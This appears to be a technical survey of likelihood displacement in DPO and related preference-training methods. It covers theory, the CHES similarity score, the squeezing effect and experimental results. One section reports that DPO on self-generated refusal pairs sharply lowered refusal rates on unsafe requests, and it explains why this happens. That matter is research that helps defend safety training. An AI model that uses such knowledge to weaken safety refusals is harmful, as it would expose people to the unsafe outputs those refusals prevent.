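
### From log-linear policies to neural networks

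Part of this structure remains when only the last layer of a language model is trained. At each position, the frozen layers supply a hidden state, and the token probabilities are log-linear in the last layer's weights. The log-likelihood of a response is a sum of concave functions, one per token, so it is also concave. The upper bound therefore still holds, and a response's log-likelihood can rise by at most the inner product of its starting gradient with the total change in the weights.

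The gap below this bound can grow with length. If training changes the scores of the possible tokens at each position by amounts within a range of width $\rho$, Hoeffding's lemma, applied at every position, limits the gap to $T\rho^2/8$ for a response of $T$ tokens. For 300 tokens, this limit is 0.375 nats when $\rho=0.1$ and 37.5 nats when $\rho=1$. Modest changes at each token can therefore make the first-order prediction almost useless for the whole response.

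The DPO loss, however, need not remain convex. Once two responses have diverged, the model predicts their later tokens from different hidden states, so the normalisers no longer cancel. The margin is then a difference of concave functions, which may be neither concave nor convex.

The DPO loss can be non-convex in a weight even when the log-likelihoods of both responses are concave in it. Suppose both responses end in the same token, which has probability 0.5 in each, and that increasing a weight $v$ raises the token's score after the dispreferred opening but has no effect after the preferred one. As $v$ decreases without limit, the dispreferred response's probability and the DPO loss both approach zero. As $v$ increases without limit, the token's probability after the dispreferred opening approaches 1, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss levels off at 0.73. A convex function on the whole real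 line cannot level off at both ends unless it is constant, so this loss is not convex.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* recovers logistic regression for sequential problems by assuming that the occupancy measure (how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there) is log-linear. The shared normaliser then cancels again. A softmax over tokens does not generally satisfy this assumption, even when only the last layer is trained.

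When all layers are trainable, the scores are no longer linear in the weights, and the log-likelihoods need not be concave. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* notes that the curvature of the DPO loss then has an additional term, which makes the loss non-convex in general. This term appears because the margin is no longer linear in the weights.

What remains is a bound for short steps. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting parameters, $\theta$ the trained ones and $g(y)$ the starting gradient of a response's log-likelihood. If the curvature of that log-likelihood never exceeds $L$ in size, then

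$$\big|\Delta(y)-g(y)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)\big|\le\frac L2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2.$$

Gopalan and colleagues use the upper half of this inequality, multiplied by $\beta$, to bound the error of a linear approximation to DPO. The error can have either sign, so a first-order prediction of a fall is reliable only if the predicted fall exceeds the right-hand side. In the earlier example, where the squared gradient norms were 4 and 9 and the inner product was 5, a step of size $C$ lowers the preferred response's log-probability by $C$ to first order, with an error of at most $1.5LC^2$. The fall is certain only if $C<2/(3L)$, which is about 0.0067 when $L=100$.

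Gopalan and colleagues apply their approximation when $\beta$ is large, because a large $\beta$ keeps the trained model within a distance of order $1/\beta$ from its starting point. Developers commonly use values of 0.1 or less, where this argument gives little reason to trust the approximation.

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) connect neural networks to log-linear policies by using a network's initial gradients $g(y)$ as the policy's features. The average of $g(y)$ under the reference is zero, so the policy matches the network's probabilities and gradients at the start. The match can fail later because the network's gradients change during training.

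They also measured how far a network moved. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on correct programs written by GPT-4o, then ran DPO with incorrect programs from different sources as the dispreferred responses. On a fixed set of 512 prompts, the average changes were:

| Source of dispreferred responses | Preferred (nats) | Dispreferred (nats) | Prompts on which the preferred response fell |
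|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model itself | −6.8 | −16.3 | 94.7% |
| The 14B model before fine-tuning | −8.2 | −44.4 | 90.4% |
| A 3B model | −10.2 | −63.5 | 87.5% |

In the log-linear approximation, a preferred response's $\Delta_w$ is at most the inner product of its starting gradient with the total change in the weights. For the actual network, this inner product is only an estimate, and the true change can be larger or smaller.

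## Which pairs of responses make the preferred one lose probability?

Convexity gives no general answer for a full neural network, so researchers have looked for properties of the training pairs that predict when the preferred response will lose probability. Most of their explanations start from the idea that the more alike two responses are, the harder it is to make one less likely without affecting the other. They measure similarity in different ways, and the choice of measure matters a great deal.

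### Near-identical responses

In *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues attributed the fall in the preferred response's probability to pairs with a small edit distance, where a few insertions, deletions or substitutions turn one response into the other. Razin and colleagues report that this analysis covers responses that differ in a single token, and that Pal and colleagues demonstrated the fall in controlled settings. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the observation as a drop in accuracy on such pairs, which led Pal and colleagues to add a term to the loss function that keeps the preferred response's likelihood high.

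A DPO step on such a pair raises the probability of the preferred response's differing token but can lower the probability of the shared text after it. In the earlier two-token example, the differing token gained $C$ and each later token lost $0.08C$.

The position of the edit therefore matters. Suppose the preferred response is a 40-token maths solution, and the dispreferred one is a copy with one wrong digit. If the digit is the last token, no shared text follows it and the preferred response gains $C$. If it is the tenth token, thirty shared tokens follow, and if each loses $0.08C$, the preferred response loses $1.4C$ overall. Both pairs have an edit distance of one, so we can't use edit distance to tell which pair makes the preferred response lose probability.

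### One-token responses when the hidden state can move

Razin and colleagues measure similarity inside the model. The last layer holds an output vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, and the token's score is the inner product of $W_z$ with the hidden state $h$. If training changes only the output vectors, a preferred response of one token always gains probability, as we saw earlier. Razin and colleagues let the hidden state change too, by treating it as a directly trainable parameter in place of all the layers that produce it.

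Their theorem for a single pair of one-token responses states that the preferred log-probability falls faster as the following quantity grows:

$$\langle W_w,W_l\rangle+\sum_{z\ne w,l}\pi(z)\,\langle W_z,\,W_w-W_l\rangle.$$

The first term measures how closely the two responses' output vectors align. The sum measures how closely the other tokens' output vectors align with the difference between those two vectors, with more weight on likelier tokens.

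The exact version of the theorem also contains terms that push the preferred response up. With $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the current probabilities of the two tokens, it rearranges to a rate of change proportional to

$$(1-p_w+p_l)\,\|h\|^2+\langle W_w-\bar W,\ W_w-W_l\rangle,\qquad \bar W=\sum_z\pi(z)W_z.$$

The first term, the effect of training the output vectors, is never negative. The second term is the effect of moving the hidden state $h$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_w-W_l$, which changes every token's score. This movement lowers the preferred token's probability if the average score rises more than the preferred token's score. With the output vectors held fixed, the model is a log-linear policy whose features are those vectors, so a third token can overtake the preferred one, as a third response did in the previous section.

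For example, let the output vectors be (1, 0) for the preferred token, (2, 0) for the dispreferred one and (−1, 0) for a third, and let the hidden state $h$ be (0, 0.5). All three scores are zero, so each token has a probability of one third. Training moves the hidden state in the direction (−1, 0), which changes the scores at rates of −1, −2 and +1. The average rate is −0.67, so this movement changes the preferred token's log-probability at a rate of −0.33. Training the output vectors contributes +0.25, for a net rate of −0.08. If the hidden state were frozen, the rate would be +0.25 and the preferred token would gain probability.

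The preferred response can lose probability only if other tokens have output vectors that lie further along $W_w-W_l$ than the preferred token's does. Alignment between the two responses is therefore not enough by itself. With only two tokens in the vocabulary, the second term equals $p_l\|W_w-W_l\|^2$, which can't be negative. If the preferred and dispreferred tokens have identical output vectors, the second term is zero whatever the other tokens are.

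Razin and colleagues tested one-token responses on Persona, a dataset in which each prompt asks whether the model would say a given statement. They ran 100 DPO steps on a single prompt, repeated this with different prompts, and kept only runs in which the loss fell at every step. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | With SFT first | Without SFT |
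|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 |

The preferred response can therefore lose probability without long responses, many training pairs or earlier supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT made the drop larger in four of the six comparisons and smaller in the other two.

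These drops occurred during only part of the run, after DPO had first sharply raised the probability of the preferred token. In the OLMo runs after SFT where Yes was preferred to No, the probability of Yes was still 0.18 higher after 100 steps than before DPO. In the corresponding Llama runs, where Sure was preferred to Yes, the probability of Sure ended 0.86 higher. Neither case counts as displacement by the usual definition, which compares the model before and after training.

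The probability of a preferred one-token response can also rise steadily when the whole network is trainable, as it did in Yuan and colleagues' sentiment test. Once training can change the hidden state, whether the preferred response gains or loses probability depends on the model's output vectors as well as the number of tokens.

### Longer responses and the CHES score

With longer responses, the hidden states at different positions also matter. Write $h^w_k$ for the hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$th token of the preferred response, and $h^l_k$ for the corresponding state in the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues assume that the responses differ from the first token. They show that, in addition to the effect of the output vectors at that token, the preferred log-likelihood falls faster as this quantity grows:

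$$\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\langle h^w_k,h^l_{k'}\rangle-\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\langle h^w_k,h^w_{k'}\rangle.$$

The first sum compares every position in the preferred response with every position in the dispreferred one. The second compares the preferred response with itself. Each coefficient $\alpha$ is the inner product of the prediction errors at the two positions being compared. The error at a position is a vector with a 1 for the actual token and zeros elsewhere, minus the vector of the model's predicted probabilities.

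Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. At one position in the preferred response, the actual token is A and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, so the error is (0.2, −0.2). At a position in the dispreferred response, the model gives A a probability of 0.6. If the actual token there is also A, the error is (0.4, −0.4) and $\alpha^-$ is 0.16. If it is B, the error is (−0.6, 0.6) and $\alpha^-$ is −0.24. Similar hidden states therefore lower the preferred response's probability when the two errors point in the same direction, and raise it when they point in opposite directions.

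This quantity is a version of the earlier gradient condition and equals $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_w\|^2$ when the gradients include only the output vectors. In Razin and colleagues' simplified model, hidden states after the first token belong to separate contexts, so changing them for the dispreferred response can't lower the preferred one's probability. In a real network, the same layers produce all the hidden states, which creates further overlap that the theorem leaves out.

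The coefficients are positive in more than 69 per cent of cases on average, across three models and two datasets. Razin and colleagues therefore set them all to one, which gives the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. With $S_w$ and $S_l$ for the sums of the hidden states in the two responses,

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2=\langle S_w,\ S_l-S_w\rangle.$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall. Computing it takes one forward pass over the dataset and no gradients.

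Suppose the preferred response has two tokens, with hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then $S_w=(2,1)$ and $\|S_w\|^2=5$. The table shows the scores for four possible dispreferred responses. The last column gives the length-normalised version, which uses the average hidden state of each response instead of the sum.

| Dispreferred response | $S_l$ | CHES | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the preferred one | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |
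| Hidden states (1, 0) and (2, 1) | (3, 1) | +2 | +0.50 |
| Hidden states (1, 0) and (0, −1) | (1, −1) | −4 | −1.00 |
| Hidden states (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (3, 2) | +3 | +0.08 |

The score is positive when $S_l$ extends further than $S_w$ in the direction of $S_w$. Identical responses therefore score zero, which is not the highest possible value, despite the score's name. This fits their effect in training, because their gradients are identical and cancel, leaving both likelihoods unchanged.

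Setting every coefficient to one is a crude simplification. With the two-token vocabulary, the true coefficient is 0.0002 if the same token has a probability of 0.99 at both positions, and 0.5 if that probability is 0.5. The score weights both cases equally, so we need experiments to tell whether it is still useful.

### Testing the score

Razin and colleagues used OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B to compute CHES scores for 5,000 random UltraFeedback pairs and for the human comparisons in AlpacaFarm, another instruction-following dataset. For each model, they selected five subsets of 512 pairs: those with the lowest scores, those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and those with the highest scores. They then ran DPO separately on each subset for one epoch, with $\beta=0.1$, and measured the average change in the log-likelihood of the preferred responses in that subset.

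On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much the log-likelihood of preferred responses fell. Training on the highest-scoring pairs caused severe falls, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the preferred responses more likely. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO.

They repeated the test with two other measures of similarity, edit distance divided by length and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden states. Neither predicted when the preferred response would lose probability. Its log-likelihood rose for almost every subset chosen with these measures, and the few falls were small.

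The failure of edit distance here shows that it is a poor way to find problematic pairs in an ordinary dataset. It doesn't refute Pal and colleagues' mechanism, because different models wrote the UltraFeedback responses, so even the closest pairs probably differ by far more than one token.

The runs were also short. With 512 pairs and a batch size of 32, one epoch has only 16 updates. Short runs suit a theory about the immediate direction of change, but they provide little evidence about longer runs, in which likelihoods can rise at first and fall later.

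The longer response is often the dispreferred one in high-scoring pairs and the preferred one in low-scoring pairs. Razin and colleagues attribute this to hidden states tending to point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99 per cent of the inner products between hidden states of different responses were positive.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect of length could be. If every inner product had the same positive value $c$, the score for responses of $T_w$ and $T_l$ tokens would be

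$$\mathrm{CHES}=c\,T_w\,(T_l-T_w).$$

A pair with a 100-token preferred response and a 200-token dispreferred one would score $10{,}000c$, and reversing the lengths would give $-20{,}000c$. The length-normalised score would be zero in both cases. The higher unnormalised score when the dispreferred response is longer fits the gradient condition, because displacement on a single pair requires the dispreferred response to have the larger gradient, and longer responses often do.

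Ranking pairs by the difference in length might therefore have predicted the falls in the preferred response's probability nearly as well as CHES, but Razin and colleagues didn't compare the two. The percentile test supports the claim that CHES predicts these falls, but it doesn't show how much of CHES's success comes from similarity in content.

### Effects of other pairs

A pair can also lose preferred likelihood because of other examples in the dataset. Razin and colleagues analyse this for one-token responses to different prompts. Another pair, with preferred token $a$ and dispreferred token $b$, affects the preferred token $y_w$ of the original prompt $x$ in proportion to

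$$\big(\mathbf 1[y_w=a]-\mathbf 1[y_w=b]+\pi(b\mid x)-\pi(a\mid x)\big)\,\langle h_x,h_{x'}\rangle,$$

where $x'$ is the other prompt and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The inner product of the two prompts' hidden states was positive for every pair of prompts they checked in a subset of Persona.

A contradictory pair, in which $y_w$ is the dispreferred token, therefore lowers the probability of $y_w$. A pair that seems unrelated can also lower it. Suppose the preferred answer to $x$ is Yes, and in another pair Sure is preferred to No. If the model gives Sure a probability of 0.2 and No a probability of 0.05 in answer to $x$, the expression in large brackets is −0.15. Training on the other pair makes Sure more likely in answer to $x$ as well, and Yes less likely.

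Removing pairs with high CHES scores can't rule out such effects, because each score concerns only one pair.

### Tokens that lose the most

Im and colleagues found that a few outlier tokens account for much of the fall in the preferred response's probability. CHES can't identify these tokens because it scores a whole response and weights every token equally.

Im and colleagues attribute displacement to the missing normaliser in the DPO loss. Their remedy adds a penalty for changing the combined likelihood of the two responses. Let $\bar\pi(y)$ be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, which is $\pi(y)^{1/T}$ for a response of $T$ tokens. The penalty is

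$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi(y_w)+\bar\pi(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2.$$

The penalty is zero when the sum of the two means has not changed. If both means start at 0.4 and the dispreferred one falls to 0.3, the preferred one must rise to 0.5 to avoid a penalty. If both fall, the penalty pushes both back up.

The method, called N-DPO, also divides the log-likelihoods in the DPO loss by length. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it kept the likelihood of preferred responses roughly constant during training. It greatly reduced the largest falls in the likelihood of individual tokens but hardly changed the overall distribution of token-level changes.

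Im and colleagues also compared the quality of the trained models. The table shows their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and their average change from the starting model on seven reasoning and common-sense benchmarks.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, N-DPO | Benchmark change, DPO | Benchmark change, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7% | 25.5% | −2.8 | −1.0 |
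| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 25.0% | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0% | 9.9% | −1.6 | +0.7 |

Length normalisation accounts for some of the difference between DPO and N-DPO, but in an ablation the penalty improved results further. Adding the same penalty to SimPO had mixed results. With OLMo, it raised the win rate from 5.2 to 8.7 per cent but lowered the average benchmark score by a further 4.1 points.

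The penalty works less directly than the argument about normalisation suggests, and is better understood as a limit on how far the two responses' average token probabilities can fall or rise together. Keeping the sum of their geometric means constant doesn't keep their total probability constant. For example, if a 200-token response's mean rises from 0.4 to 0.5, its log-likelihood rises by about 45 nats.

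Im and colleagues explain the effect on outliers by a factor of one over the token's probability in each token's gradient, which should make unlikely tokens dominate. But, as with Yan and colleagues' similar argument, most of this factor cancels when the gradient is taken with respect to the model's scores (logits) instead of its probabilities. The gradient for the score of a token with a probability of $10^{-7}$ is about twice that for a token with a probability of 0.5, not millions of times as large. The penalty still acts more strongly on unlikely tokens than on nearly certain ones.

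### Who wrote the responses?

The source of the responses affects how similar they are and how much the preferred one's likelihood can rise. Tajwar and colleagues found that sampling responses from the model being trained generally improved performance, but they suggested that similar pairs cause displacement. A model's own answers to a prompt often resemble each other, so this sampling might improve the model while making displacement more common.

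In experiments on unsafe prompts, Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from the model they were about to train, and labelled refusals as preferred. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The preferred responses lost likelihood during DPO. The same happened when they trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two non-refusals. Both kinds of pair tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal.

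When they instead paired refusals with non-refusals that a range of other models had written, the preferred responses gained likelihood. This fits the similarity account, but the learning rate was also five times lower for the second dataset, and responses from other models have more room to gain likelihood than the model's own samples, as we saw earlier.

In the code experiments by Cai and colleagues, the preferred responses fell by 0.72 nats per nat of margin when the fine-tuned model wrote the dispreferred programs, and by 0.19 when a weaker 3B model wrote them. This is consistent with the similarity account. The total fall was still larger with the weaker model's programs, because the margin grew by 53.3 nats, compared with 9.5 for the fine-tuned model's. A dissimilar dispreferred response may therefore reduce the fall per nat of margin but allow training to continue until the total fall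 is larger.

Generating fresh responses throughout training doesn't prevent the problem either. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples a group of answers from the current model and compares each answer's reward with the group average, rather than using fixed pairs and a margin relative to a reference model. When correct answers earn a reward of one and incorrect answers zero, GRPO trains the model to make correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely. If six of eight answers are correct, each incorrect answer gets three times the weight of each correct one. Deng and colleagues updated the model once on each maths question, starting from the same model each time, and found that correct answers sometimes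 gained very little likelihood or lost some. The gains were smallest when incorrect answers were nearly right or had only a formatting error. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes similar cases in models that use a search engine, including one in which the incorrect attempt was longer and less likely than the correct one. When Deng and colleagues ignored the incorrect answers, correct ones gained more likelihood on most questions, but the average performance of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was 1.3 per cent lower than with ordinary GRPO.

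## Where does the lost probability go, and when does that do harm?

When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. In the earlier three-response example, Policy B moved most of the probability to a response that was in no training pair. Whether that does harm depends on how good that response is. Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse.

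### Gains through the hidden state

For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues also derive which other tokens gain. A DPO step changes the output vectors of the preferred and dispreferred tokens only, so any other token's score changes only because the hidden state moves. Its movement in the direction $W_w-W_l$ changes the score of a token $z$ in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\ W_w-W_l\rangle.$$

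The change in the normaliser is the same for every token, so among the tokens outside the pair, those with the highest inner products gain the most.

The tokens that gain probability can mean the opposite of the preferred answer. In the example from the previous section, the preferred, dispreferred and third tokens had output vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 0). Suppose these tokens are No, Never and Yes, and the first coordinate measures how negative an answer is. Never has a larger first coordinate than No, so favouring No over Never moves the hidden state towards Yes. The log-probability of Yes initially rises at a rate of 1.67, while the log-probabilities of No and Never fall at rates of 0.08 and 1.58.

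Razin and colleagues explain such cases by splitting $W_w-W_l$ into a part along $W_w$ and a part perpendicular to it. Tokens that align with the perpendicular part can gain probability even if they are unrelated to the preferred answer. The perpendicular part was longer in all six combinations of model and token pair they measured, but its length is a poor guide to harm. It was most dominant for Gemma-2B with No preferred to Never (3.14 against 0.16), and in those runs the probability went mostly to No, the preferred token.

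### What gained in the one-prompt runs

In the one-prompt Persona runs that began with SFT, the preferred token's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96 at some point during training. The table shows which tokens had gained the most probability since the start of DPO. Each figure is an average over the runs in which that token was among the top three gainers. "␣" marks a token that begins with a space.

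| Model, loss and pair | After 5 steps | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, DPO, No over Never | Yes +0.40 | ␣no +0.90 | ␣No +0.44, ␣no +0.40 |
| OLMo-1B, IPO, No over Never | No +0.13, Yes +0.05 | Yes +0.50 | ␣no +0.94 |
| Gemma-2B, DPO, No over Never | No +0.82 | No +0.86 | No +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO, Yes over No | Yes +0.53 | Yes +0.24, ␣yes +0.21 | ␣yes +0.69, yes +0.26 |

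Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" temporarily made "Yes" much more likely in all eight stable DPO runs. A developer who stopped after five steps would have a model that often gave the opposite of the preferred answer. By step 25, the probability had moved from "Yes" to "no" with a leading space, which is the same answer as the preferred one.

We can't tell from the size of a fall in the preferred response's probability whether it is harmful. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes had one of the largest falls, but this was harmless because nearly all the probability went to other spellings of "yes". When the same model learned to prefer Sure to Yes, the probability of Sure fell less, but Maybe, Perhaps, Never and No each gained between 0.11 and 0.34 in one of the five runs by step 5.

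### The squeezing effect

A different mechanism moves probability to whatever was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, and it follows from the softmax alone.

Suppose a training step lowers the log-probability of one token $l$, and treat the scores as the trainable parameters. The gradient of $\log\pi_l$ with respect to the score of token $j$ is $\mathbf 1[j=l]-\pi_j$. A step of size $\eta$ against this gradient raises the score of every other token by $\eta$ times its own probability, so the likeliest token gets the largest increase. Here is one step with $\eta=1$ that pushes down the third of three tokens:

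| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Change in score | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Probability after | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The second token loses more than a quarter of its probability, even though the step didn't target it. If the first two tokens had gained the probability the third one lost, in proportion to their own probabilities, the second would have risen to about 0.22.

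For a small step, a token $j$ other than $l$ gains probability only if

$$\pi_j>\sum_i\pi_i^2-\pi_l.$$

In the example the right-hand side is 0.44, so only the first token gains. When the model is confident, the sum of squares is large, which raises the right-hand side and makes more tokens lose. Pushing down a likely token lowers the right-hand side, so more tokens can gain. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, for example, pushing down the third token makes both of the others more likely.

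Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why training often works better on the model's own samples. Those samples tend to consist of tokens to which the model assigns high probability, while a dispreferred response from another source may be in a "valley" of very low probability. DPO initially gives every pair the same weight, even if the model would never have produced the dispreferred response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports squeezing in models that process both images and text, and attributes it to dispreferred responses that are "easy negatives".

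*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains squeezing by the curvature of the loss. Ordinary gradient descent shrinks prediction errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most, and reversing the sign of the update makes errors grow fastest in those directions. The paper treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing. Keeping them separate is clearer, because displacement is the fall in the preferred response's probability and squeezing is one account of where that probability goes.

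### When squeezing applies to DPO

DPO pushes the dispreferred response down and the preferred one up in the same step, and this can remove the squeezing effect. When the two candidate tokens follow the same text, the model makes one prediction $\pi$ for both, and the gradient of the margin with respect to the score of token $j$ is

$$\big(\mathbf 1[j=w]-\pi_j\big)-\big(\mathbf 1[j=l]-\pi_j\big)=\mathbf 1[j=w]-\mathbf 1[j=l].$$

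The $\pi_j$ terms cancel, so the scores of all other tokens do not change. If the second token in the example is the preferred one, a step of size one changes the probabilities from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to about (0.55, 0.42, 0.03), so the preferred token gains probability and the most likely token loses it.

Squeezing therefore can't explain the one-prompt runs, in which both responses were single tokens after the same prompt, but the movement of the hidden state can.

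After two longer responses diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different text, so the $\pi_j$ terms no longer cancel. At each later position, DPO applies the one-sided push from the table to the dispreferred response and ordinary maximum-likelihood training to the preferred one. The squeezing therefore happens in the predictions that follow the dispreferred text. It affects the preferred response only to the extent that shared parameters carry it over, and that extent has to be measured experimentally. Ren and Sutherland's simplified formula for the DPO gradient leaves out the predicted probabilities, so it omits the terms their explanation depends on.

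### Tracking the probability in training

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two small Qwen1.5 models, on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the probability of responses that the models never trained on, such as ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred and dispreferred answers.

None of the tracked responses gained likelihood during DPO. Rephrasings of the preferred response fell faster than the preferred response itself, which DPO directly pushes up. Rephrasings of the dispreferred response fell faster than rephrasings of the preferred response, but more slowly than the dispreferred response itself.

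To find which tokens had gained probability, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred response and added up the log-probabilities. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. For comparison, the log-likelihood of the preferred responses had risen from −130 to −90 during SFT. The most likely tokens don't form a text that the model would write, because each is predicted from the preferred response up to that point, not from the most likely tokens at earlier positions. But the rise shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated, as squeezing would make them. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration is one reason why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after preference training.

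Mouiche and Bahi found the same pattern with Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. The summed log-probability of the most likely tokens rose by 5.85 nats, while the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.90 nats and that of unrelated responses fell by 27.55. A plot of only the training pairs would leave out the drop for unrelated responses, the largest of these changes.

If squeezing is strongest when the dispreferred response is unlikely, making that response more likely before DPO should weaken the squeezing. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running SFT on both responses instead of only the preferred one. The table shows how often judges preferred the resulting model to one trained with the usual SFT, after both had the same amount of DPO.

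| Epochs of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra SFT made the model slightly worse before DPO but better after it. It also meant that the most likely tokens gained less probability and other responses lost probability more slowly.

When Mouiche and Bahi tried the same remedy, unrelated responses lost 20.27 nats instead of 27.55, but preferred responses lost 12.20 nats, slightly more than without it. The smaller loss for unrelated responses is what we would expect from weaker squeezing. Preferred responses still lost about as much as before, which suggests that something other than squeezing was mainly responsible for their loss, at least in this run.

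### Training a model to refuse

The one-prompt runs are artificial, and the opposite answers faded quickly. But Razin and colleagues also found a case where the harm lasted to the end of training. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to try to make them refuse more. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of 450 unsafe requests. The models wrote both answers to each prompt (see the previous section), and refusals counted as preferred.

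| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the falls on held-out prompts were similar. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the result can't be explained by the loss of helpfulness that often accompanies more refusals in safety training.

Most pairs contained two refusals, and a separate reward model decided which one was better. Such a pair resembles the example of preferring "No" over "Never". It trains the model only to favour one refusal over the other, and when both become less likely, compliance can become more likely. After DPO, the models complied with some prompts for which both of their earlier responses had been refusals.

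Razin and colleagues then removed the pairs they considered dangerous under their theory. They ranked the pairs by length-normalised CHES score, which compares the hidden states of the two responses, and trained on only the 5 per cent with the lowest scores. This prevented the fall in refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss on the full dataset also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates further, even though they had tuned the SFT term's weight to maximise refusals. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5 per cent, but when they kept more, refusal rates fell again.

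The amount of training complicates this comparison. After some exclusions and a split into training and test prompts, the full training set had about 370 pairs, or 12 updates at a batch size of 32. Five per cent of that is about 18 pairs, less than one batch. A model updated only once has little opportunity to stop refusing. Training on a random 5 per cent would separate the effect of choosing low-scoring pairs from the effect of training less. But less training alone should not raise the refusal rate above its starting point, so the choice of pairs probably contributed.

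The lowest-scoring pairs mostly had one refusal and one non-refusal, so a developer could have selected nearly the same pairs without CHES by dropping every pair in which the judge gave both answers the same label. The score would be more useful for data without such labels, but Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES improves general instruction-following. They also don't claim that this kind of harm is common, since developers have trained many capable models with DPO.

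### Does a higher likelihood mean better answers?

Outside refusal training, a fall in the preferred response's likelihood often does no visible harm. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on GSM8K rose by six points even though correct solutions became less likely. Even a perfect optimiser of the RLHF objective would make many mediocre preferred responses less likely.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, directly measured the relation between likelihood and quality. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and Cohere's 35-billion-parameter Command R with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, trying six settings of each method's main coefficient. The training data were UltraFeedback and a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs. During training, they recorded the average log-likelihood per token of preferred responses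 in the validation set. To measure quality, they used a reward model to compare the trained model's answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models, and converted the difference in reward into a probability of winning.

The probability of winning was highest for models that gave preferred responses an intermediate likelihood. The models with the largest gap between the likelihoods of preferred and dispreferred responses were not the best. On UltraFeedback, a quadratic curve fitted win probability against likelihood with 24 per cent less error than a straight line for the 7B model, and 26 per cent less for the 35B model. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, but these figures correspond to removing over 40 per cent of the line's unexplained variance, a large improvement for one extra parameter. Differences in length don't seem to explain the pattern, since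 the correlation between likelihood and answer length was weak and not statistically significant for either model.

The best likelihood also depends on the task. Shi and colleagues tested the models on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and found that accuracy rose with the likelihood of the preferred responses. The models' answers were more varied in wording at lower likelihoods, and the researchers attribute the early improvement in win probability to this diversity. A developer who cares mainly about factual recall would therefore have more reason to worry about falling likelihoods than one training a model for open-ended writing.

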